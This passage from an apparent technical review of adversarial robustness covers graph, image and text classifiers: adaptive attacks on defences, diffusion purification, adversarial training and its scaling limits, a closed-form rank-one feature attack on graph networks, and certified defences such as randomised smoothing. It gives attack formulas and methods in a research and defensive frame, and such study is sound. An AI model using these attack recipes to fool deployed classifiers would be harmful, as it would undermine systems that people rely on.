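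|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8% / 79.1% | 74.8% / 77.8% | 74.5% / 76.9% |
| Citeseer | 72.7% / 75.3% | 69.5% / 73.4% | 69.2% / 72.4% |
| Polblogs | 87.8% / 88.8% | 84.7% / 87.6% | 84.4% / 86.6% |
| Pubmed | 87.2% / 88.6% | 84.9% / 87.2% | 84.6% / 86.3% |

This is a much better test than reusing graphs made for other defences, and the advantage remains. Oddly, the informed attack lowered the score of SG-GSR alone by 2.3 to 3.2 points but that of the version with new nodes by only 1.2 to 1.9, although the attacker had learned much more about the second. The new nodes may make the network sturdier, or the attack may not yet make good use of what the attacker knows.

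The last column gives some support to the second explanation. Once the gradients included the edge selection, the defended networks lost about one more point and the undefended ones only 0.3, so the defence's advantage shrank on every graph. Including more of the generator might shrink it further. Both versions of the attack are variants of Metattack, whereas the 2022 study tried several methods against each defence and kept the strongest result at every budget. As described, neither version tests whether changes to the original graph could cause the generator to produce harmful nodes. Wang and colleagues say the results don't show that the defence is immune to every informed attack.

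### Purifying images

For images, the counterpart of deleting edges is purification, which replaces a picture with a more natural one before classifying it. The denoisers and smoothing filters that Sharma and colleagues got past with low-frequency perturbations were simple forms of this. Newer purifiers use a diffusion model trained on natural pictures. The defender first adds random noise,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-a}\;z,$$

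where $x+\delta$ is the perturbed picture, $z$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1 and $a$ sets the mixture. The model then removes the noise in many small steps. The hope is that the noise drowns out the perturbation and that the model, which knows only natural pictures, will not put it back.

Noise alone can't erase an adversarial perturbation. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the full budget of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Suppose the defender adds very heavy noise, with a standard deviation of 0.25 per value on a scale from 0 to 1. An observer who knew the perturbation could combine the evidence from all the values, and the noisy pictures with and without it would differ by 1.74/0.25, or about seven standard deviations. The model that removes the noise therefore also has to recognise the perturbation as unnatural and remove it.

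Purification therefore depends on perturbations leaving the data manifold. As a rough estimate from Shamir and colleagues' measurements, an ideal purifier that removed everything pointing off the manifold would raise the typical perturbation length an attacker needs on CIFAR-10 from 0.3 to about 1.9, slightly over the budget. Many pictures would then be safe, but those closer to the decision boundary would still be vulnerable.

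Real purifiers can't reach this ideal, because moving a picture onto an estimated manifold also changes the picture. Shamir and colleagues' reconstructions of CIFAR-10 pictures were more than four times as far from the originals as the largest allowed perturbation would have moved them. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation, but also more of the detail that the classifier needs. Even a perfect purifier would let through the adversarial examples that Stutz and colleagues found on the manifold, since they already look like natural members of their class.

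Purifiers are also hard to test properly. They add new random noise to every picture and remove it in many steps, so one run gives an attacker only a noisy estimate of which changes would survive. An evaluation has to average over many runs and follow the gradient through all the steps, which takes a lot of computing power. A test that does less may make a purifier look robust only because the attack was too weak. A purifier followed by a classifier is a classifier that never rejects an input, so its claimed accuracy can be compared directly with that of the best robust classifiers at the same limit on perturbation size. If the claimed accuracy is far higher, the purifier should be tested with a stronger attack before anyone relies on it.

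### Repairing text

The word-frequency detector repairs text much as Jaccard-GCN repairs graphs, and it too lost most of its benefit once attacks targeted it. Wang, Xiong and He's defence, which takes a vote over randomly reworded copies of the text, held up much better in the same kind of test.

The vote relies only on the altered text being fragile, whichever words the attacker chooses. Its copies are random, like a purifier's noise, so it needs the same kind of test, averaged over that randomness, to show whether it removes the perturbation or only makes it harder for an attacker to find.

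## Can knowledge of the worst perturbations make the model itself more robust?

Adversarial training changes the model itself by training it on inputs perturbed to fool it, whereas detectors and filters only try to keep such inputs away from the model. The defender needs a search that finds strong perturbations within the budget, but doesn't need to know what they look like. Some researchers have tried to replace the search with a formula for the worst perturbation, or to prove that no perturbation within the budget can succeed.

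### Training against the strongest attack

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that most raises the loss on a picture $x$ with label $y$. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of these worst losses.

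Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates the solution with PGD. For each batch of pictures, Bartoldson and colleagues start from random perturbations and take ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. They then update the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. They attack the next batch using the updated network, so if the network has learned to resist one kind of pattern, the search moves on to another.

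Adversarial training therefore depends on only one property of successful perturbations, that they raise the loss enough to change the answer. Every successful perturbation has this property by definition, so an attacker can't avoid it.

A linear classifier shows both the benefit and the drawback of adversarial training. The worst max-norm perturbation of size $\epsilon$ lowers its margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so no search is needed to find it. In the earlier example with two measurements, the first averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the attacker can shift each by 0.15, adversarial training would give the second no weight, because an attack can push its average past zero. Accuracy under attack rises from about 60% to 80%, but accuracy without an attack falls from 92% to 84%, because the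 classifier no longer uses half of the evidence.

The search for perturbations during training has to be strong. A single gradient step takes much less computation than ten, but it can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that single-step training with a budget of 12/255 produced a CIFAR-10 network with 80.2% accuracy on normal pictures and 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The network had apparently learned to make that one step harmless while staying vulnerable to others. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar result for a smaller network. Ten-step training kept 22.3% accuracy at 16/255, while a method that used less computation and had reached 40.2% at 8/255 dropped to zero.

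### How robust are the best models?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack. In its ranking from late 2020, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 94.8% accuracy without an attack and 0.0% under attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 44.0% accuracy under attack, and the best entry had 65.9%. Some methods meant to give a network a desirable property did little better than no defence. Accuracy under attack was 1.4% for one that regularised the network using the data manifold and 0.3% for one that shaped its Jacobian.

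*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on the later leaderboard with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust entry for each test. The last column is the average loss of normal accuracy across all entries for which Bunzel found an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture.

| Test | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, no attack | Average cost, same architecture |
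|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The CIFAR-10 record rose by about nine points in four years but has not risen since 2024, the date of the newest model on the leaderboard. All four leading entries use MeanSparse, which makes the features of an already trained network sparser. Steps of this kind can make gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the vulnerability, so the last point or two of robust accuracy would be more certain if tested with an attack designed for them.

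A drop in accuracy from 99.5% to 93.6% means about 13 times as many errors on normal pictures. Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary one exaggerates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, since the architectures differ. Comparing models of the same architecture may understate the loss, because the leading robust networks are trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures, and an ordinary network would probably also improve with that much extra data.

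### Would more computing power be enough?

With ten attack steps, each training step costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted the results to

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are.

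The fit helped them use computing power more efficiently. With the same amount of training compute, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one point more than the previous record holder with 267 million. Their largest run reached 73.7%. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic data. Matching human performance, which they also estimate at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from training runs of about $10^{21}$ operations, nearly nine orders of magnitude fewer.

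Part of the remaining gap comes from invalid test pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. They judged 727 of the pictures invalid because too few of the four could recognise the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human participants gave the same wrong answer. Some of the altered pictures clearly showed an object of another class.

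An adversarial perturbation by definition leaves the correct answer the same, so these changes shouldn't count. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The 17-point gap is a better measure of what the network still gets wrong, though it depends on three people who knew the study and on the assumption that they would have classified all the other pictures correctly.

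The invalid pictures also show that what successful perturbations look like depends on the model. Those that work against ordinary networks usually look like noise. Most of these fail against a robust network, and some of the perturbations that still succeed change what people see in the picture.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) agrees that scale alone doesn't solve the problem for images. It adds that attacks also improve with more computing power, so an experiment that holds the attacker's effort fixed is weak evidence of which side gains when both use more computing power.

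### A formula for the worst perturbation

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into searching for perturbations, so Liu and colleagues hope to use the low-rank structure they report to reduce that computation. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) go further and replace the search with a formula. Their attacker changes node features but not edges.

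They start by removing the nonlinear function from the graph convolutional network. The $L$ layers then reduce to $\hat{A}^L X W$, where $X$ holds the features and $W$ is the product of all the weight matrices. A change $\Delta X$ in the features changes the scores by $\hat{A}^L \Delta X\, W$, and the attacker makes this as large as possible:

$$\max_{\Delta X}\ \big\|\hat{A}^{L}\,\Delta X\,W\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta X\|_F^2 \le \gamma.$$

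The first norm is the largest singular value of the matrix. The second is its length when all the entries are treated as one long vector. Mafi and colleagues prove that for a connected graph an optimal perturbation is

$$\Delta X^{\star} = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\|\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}\|_2}\; w_1^{\top}.$$

The column $\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}$ contains the square root of each node's number of links, counting one link from each node to itself, so the graph determines how much each node changes. The row $w_1^\top$ is the direction in feature space that the weights amplify most, and it determines which features change. Because the result is one column times one row, it has rank one.

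The idea of the proof fits in a few lines. The largest singular value of a product of matrices can't exceed the product of their largest singular values. For $\hat{A}^L$ that value is 1, for $\Delta X$ it is at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$, and for $W$ we can call it $\sigma_1$, so no perturbation can change the scores by more than $\sqrt{\gamma}\,\sigma_1$. To reach this limit, the attacker needs a pattern over the nodes that $\hat{A}$ doesn't shrink. If node $j$ has the value $\sqrt{d_j}$, mixing gives node $i$

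$$\sum_{j} \frac{\sqrt{d_j}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}} = \frac{d_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} = \sqrt{d_i},$$

where the sum runs over node $i$ and its neighbours. The pattern passes through every layer unchanged. Combining it with the direction that $W$ amplifies most gives the formula. (Mafi and colleagues reach the same result by a longer route, through the eigenvectors of $\hat{A}$.)

In the earlier graph of six papers, C and D have four links each and the others have three, counting each paper's link to itself. If the whole perturbation has length 1, C and D change by 0.45 each and the others by 0.39 each. All six move in the same feature direction, so averaging over neighbours can't cancel the change.

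### Are both factors needed?

Mafi and colleagues tested the formula on networks with the nonlinear function restored. They replaced one factor at a time with a random vector of the same length. The table shows the accuracy lost to each attack, in percentage points, and to two gradient attacks with the same budget.

| Graph | Random features, nodes by formula | Random nodes, features by formula | Full formula | One gradient step | PGD, 40 steps |
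|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.0 | 1.5 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| CiteSeer | 0.0 | 2.4 | 12.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | 0.1 | 11.2 | 57.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
| PubMed | 0.1 | 11.1 | 43.7 | 47.8 | 64.1 |

Neither factor has much effect without the other, which fits the theorem. But the comparison overstates the importance of node degree. A random vector has positive and negative entries, so neighbouring nodes move in opposite directions and the changes partly cancel. When Mafi and colleagues instead changed every node by the same amount in the direction $w_1$, the attack was only 3 to 10 points weaker than with the full formula. Most of the effect evidently comes from moving all the nodes in the same direction.

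PGD did more damage than the formula on all four graphs, and even a single gradient step did more on two of them. One reason is that the formula maximises the change in the scores rather than the number of errors. It pushes every node's scores in much the same direction, so it can't cause errors on nodes that already belong to the class it pushes towards. Mafi and colleagues try the perturbation with both signs and keep the more harmful one, but PGD can push each node towards whichever wrong class is closest.

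The linear approximation is another reason. Mafi and colleagues argue that its optimum is an upper limit for the real network, but this is false when weights cancel. Suppose a network takes one input $x$ and adds the outputs of two hidden units, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. Its output is the absolute value of $x$. Without the nonlinear function, the two units cancel and the output is always zero, so the linear version predicts that no perturbation has any effect.

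For an attack on a single node $t$, the paper derives a second rank-one formula. The change in the lead of a wrong class $c'$ over the correct class $c^*$ is

$$g^{\top}\,\Delta X\,h, \quad \text{with} \quad g = \hat{A}^{L}_{:,t}, \quad h = W(e_{c'} - e_{c^*}).$$

Here $g$ records how strongly each node influences the target, and $h$ records which features favour the wrong class. The best perturbation is proportional to $g h^\top$, which is the gradient of the linear network worked out by hand and plays the same role as the vector $w$ in the cat-and-dog classifier. With five words changed per target, the attack fooled the network on 23.0% of nodes in Cora and took about 5 milliseconds per node, compared with 19.5% and 350 milliseconds for Nettack.

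### When does the perturbation transfer?

The node factor depends only on the graph, so Mafi and colleagues expect an attack to transfer to another architecture if the two models share the direction $w_1$. They tested perturbations made for a graph convolutional network on four other architectures. On Cora-ML and PubMed, whose features are continuous, the accuracy loss was 97% to 104% of the loss on the original network. PGD and the single gradient step transferred about equally well, so the transfer doesn't depend on the special form of the perturbation.

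On Cora and CiteSeer, whose features record only whether a word is present, between 20% and 73% of the effect carried over, compared with 64% to 92% for PGD. The single gradient step also transferred better, at 57% to 91%, so PGD's advantage can't come mainly from its repeated optimisation, which is the explanation Mafi and colleagues give. The full-graph attacks on these two graphs also change word indicators by fractions, which no edit to a document could do.

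The paper also tests three small heterophilous graphs of university web pages. On average, the formula did 7 to 12 points more damage than PGD, although the network was already wrong on 38% to 60% of the nodes before any attack. Mafi and colleagues consider the theorem a looser fit for these graphs because they measure a largest eigenvalue of about 2.2 to 2.3 for the normalised adjacency matrix. But their proof requires this eigenvalue to be exactly 1, whatever the homophily, so the experiments must have used a different matrix from the one in the theorem. This may be because the links between web pages have a direction.

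### Training along one direction

The defence derived from the formula, called SepAT, asks the network to give nearly the same output when the worst perturbation is added or subtracted. It minimises

$$L + \lambda\big\|W^{(0)}\big\|_F^2 + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{u}\sum_{s=\pm 1}\big\|f_\theta(X + s\,\Delta X^{\star})_u - f_\theta(X)_u\big\|^2,$$

where $L$ is the usual loss, the second term is ordinary weight decay, and $u$ runs over the $n$ labelled nodes. Both signs are necessary because the nonlinear function responds differently to increases and decreases. Training recomputes $w_1$ after each update, which costs little, and raises the size of the perturbation gradually over the first 50 passes.

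Mafi and colleagues explain why penalising large weights directly, though simpler, doesn't make the model more robust. The damage is proportional to $\sigma_1$, so halving all the weights halves the effect of the perturbation. But it also halves the margin between classes, so the same perturbation still changes the answer.

| Graph | No attack: ordinary / SepAT | Attacked by the formula: ordinary / SepAT |
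|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% / 82.2% | 16.0% / 41.3% |
| CiteSeer | 69.9% / 68.2% | 15.4% / 33.2% |
| PubMed | 78.1% / 75.9% | 40.6% / 42.6% |

The gains on Cora and CiteSeer are large relative to the small loss of normal accuracy. On PubMed, the network loses 2.2 points of normal accuracy for a gain of 2.0.

All of these results are for the attack that SepAT trains against. Mafi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested SepAT against attacks in other spectral directions. They don't report its accuracy under PGD either, though PGD was the stronger attack on every citation graph. Image networks given single-step adversarial training learned to resist one quickly computed perturbation but kept none of their accuracy under a stronger attack. SepAT could fail in the same way if training made $w_1$ harmless but left the model vulnerable in a neighbouring direction.

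The doctoral thesis *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) constrains the weights without singling out one direction. It links a graph network's expected robustness to how close its weight matrices are to orthonormal, and keeps them close to orthonormal during training. An orthonormal matrix amplifies all the directions it uses equally, so none of them is especially weak for an attacker to find.

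### Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to others?

Adversarial training prepares a network for the perturbations in its budget, and a different budget may allow quite different ones. For example, the cat-and-dog classifier is linear, with 3,072 small weights. It withstands any perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5, because an attack needs length 0.90, but a max-norm change of about 4/255 fools it. A linear classifier that uses only one pixel, with weight 1 and a margin of 0.3, withstands a max-norm change of 8/255, but a Euclidean length of 0.3 is enough to fool it, because the attacker can put the whole change on that pixel.

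For CIFAR-10, full robustness to changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value guarantees robustness only up to a Euclidean length of 0.031, one sixteenth of the usual 0.5. Conversely, full robustness up to length 0.5 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 2.3/255 in each pixel value. Any robustness beyond these guarantees has to come from what the network happened to learn.

*Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points for ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. This is presumably the accuracy they lose when the attacker can choose the norm. The number needs confirmation, because the paper's list of models credits a 71.07% result to different researchers than Bartoldson and colleagues do. Changes that don't fit any norm can do more harm, as the image-generator attacks on Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained network did.

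A defender can train against several kinds of perturbation by running one attack per norm on each picture and using whichever perturbation raises the loss most. This multiplies the computation needed for the search, and the network has to stop using every feature that any of the attacks can reverse. It also doesn't protect against kinds of change that the defender didn't think of.

### Proofs that cover every perturbation

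A model's accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more errors. A certified defence gives a lower limit by proving, for individual inputs, that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer.

Randomised smoothing, the voting method that Zhu and colleagues used on graphs, obtains such a proof for images by adding different random noise to each copy of a picture. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per value, and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would be classified as "cat". A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of copies by $\|\delta\|_2$. The share of "cat" answers falls fastest if the boundary between "cat" and everything else is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. Even then, the share is still at least

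$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function from the discussion of spurious words. This stays above one half, and the vote therefore stays "cat", as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, no perturbation shorter than 0.58 can change the answer, regardless of its form or what the attacker knows.

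The defender has to estimate $p$ from samples, which limits the guarantee. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies are classified as "cat", the defender can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a safe length of 0.95. To cover the full length of 1.74 that a budget of 8/255 allows, $p$ would have to be within about two trillionths of 1 at this noise level. More noise extends the safe length but makes the pictures harder to classify.

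Proven accuracy on images has been far below measured accuracy. In the results Tramèr collected in 2021, proven accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about half of measured accuracy for perturbations of up to 4/255. RobustBench leaves verified defences out of its ranking.

For text, the number of allowed changes is finite but usually too large to check them all. With naive Bayes, one can still find the worst version quickly, because the score is a sum over words and the attacker's best choice for each word doesn't depend on the others. If a review has a log-odds of 3 in favour of "negative", and the worst substitutes for its words lower that by a total of 2.4, no combination of substitutes can change the answer.

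For neural networks, the defender has to compute bounds instead of an exact answer. For every word, the defender draws a box around the embeddings of all its permitted substitutes and calculates how far the box can spread at each layer. If a box has centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, a layer that computes $Wx + b$ turns it into one with centre $Wc + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the text is safe, meaning that no permitted substitution can change the prediction. The boxes also contain points that no real substitution produces, so the method may fail to certify some safe texts.

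A certificate for text covers only the substitutes on the list. If the list leaves out "films" as a replacement for "film", the proof does not apply to that swap. If the list includes words that change the meaning, the model has to keep its answer even when the correct answer changes.

### Designing a defence from a property

A defence based on a property of successful attacks should start with a statement of that property precise enough to test. For example, for a linear graph network and a target node whose correct class leads by $m$, every successful change to the features satisfies $g^\top \Delta X\, h \ge m$ for some wrong class. This specifies the quantity, the threshold and the kind of change allowed, whereas "attacks follow the network's sensitive directions" is too vague to test.

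The next task is to show that the property is necessary within the budget. In the linear case this follows from the algebra, and it gives a condition for safety. If

$$m > \sqrt{\gamma}\;\|g\|_2\,\|h\|_2$$

for every wrong class, no change to the features within the budget can succeed. For a real network, the researcher can look for a counterexample by running PGD and removing the component along $g h^\top$ after each step. If none turns up, only a certificate can settle the matter. Mafi and colleagues' first theorem doesn't meet this requirement even for the linear network, because it describes the strongest perturbation and leaves open what weaker but successful ones look like.

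The defence should then act on the model wherever possible. A detector can't measure $g^\top \Delta X\, h$ because it has no access to the unaltered features, but training can increase $m$ relative to $\|g\|\,\|h\|$. Using this ratio also avoids the problem with shrinking the weights, since that reduces $m$ and $\|g\|\,\|h\|$ together. For some proposed causes, such as superposition, we don't yet know how to change the model in this way.

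The final test needs an attacker who knows the property and tries to succeed without it, as in the attacks designed for individual graph defences. *RobustBench*, the paper describing the leaderboard, recommends additional adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack indicates that a result may be too high. The choice of standard attack also affects the measured robustness. One CIFAR-10 network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack.

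Another useful test is to raise the perturbation budget until the attacker can replace the input entirely. If accuracy doesn't collapse, the attack is too weak to support any claim about smaller budgets. People should check a sample of the successful perturbations, since some may have changed the correct answer. The results should also cover perturbations measured in other norms and include the accuracy on unperturbed inputs of an undefended model with the same architecture and training data.
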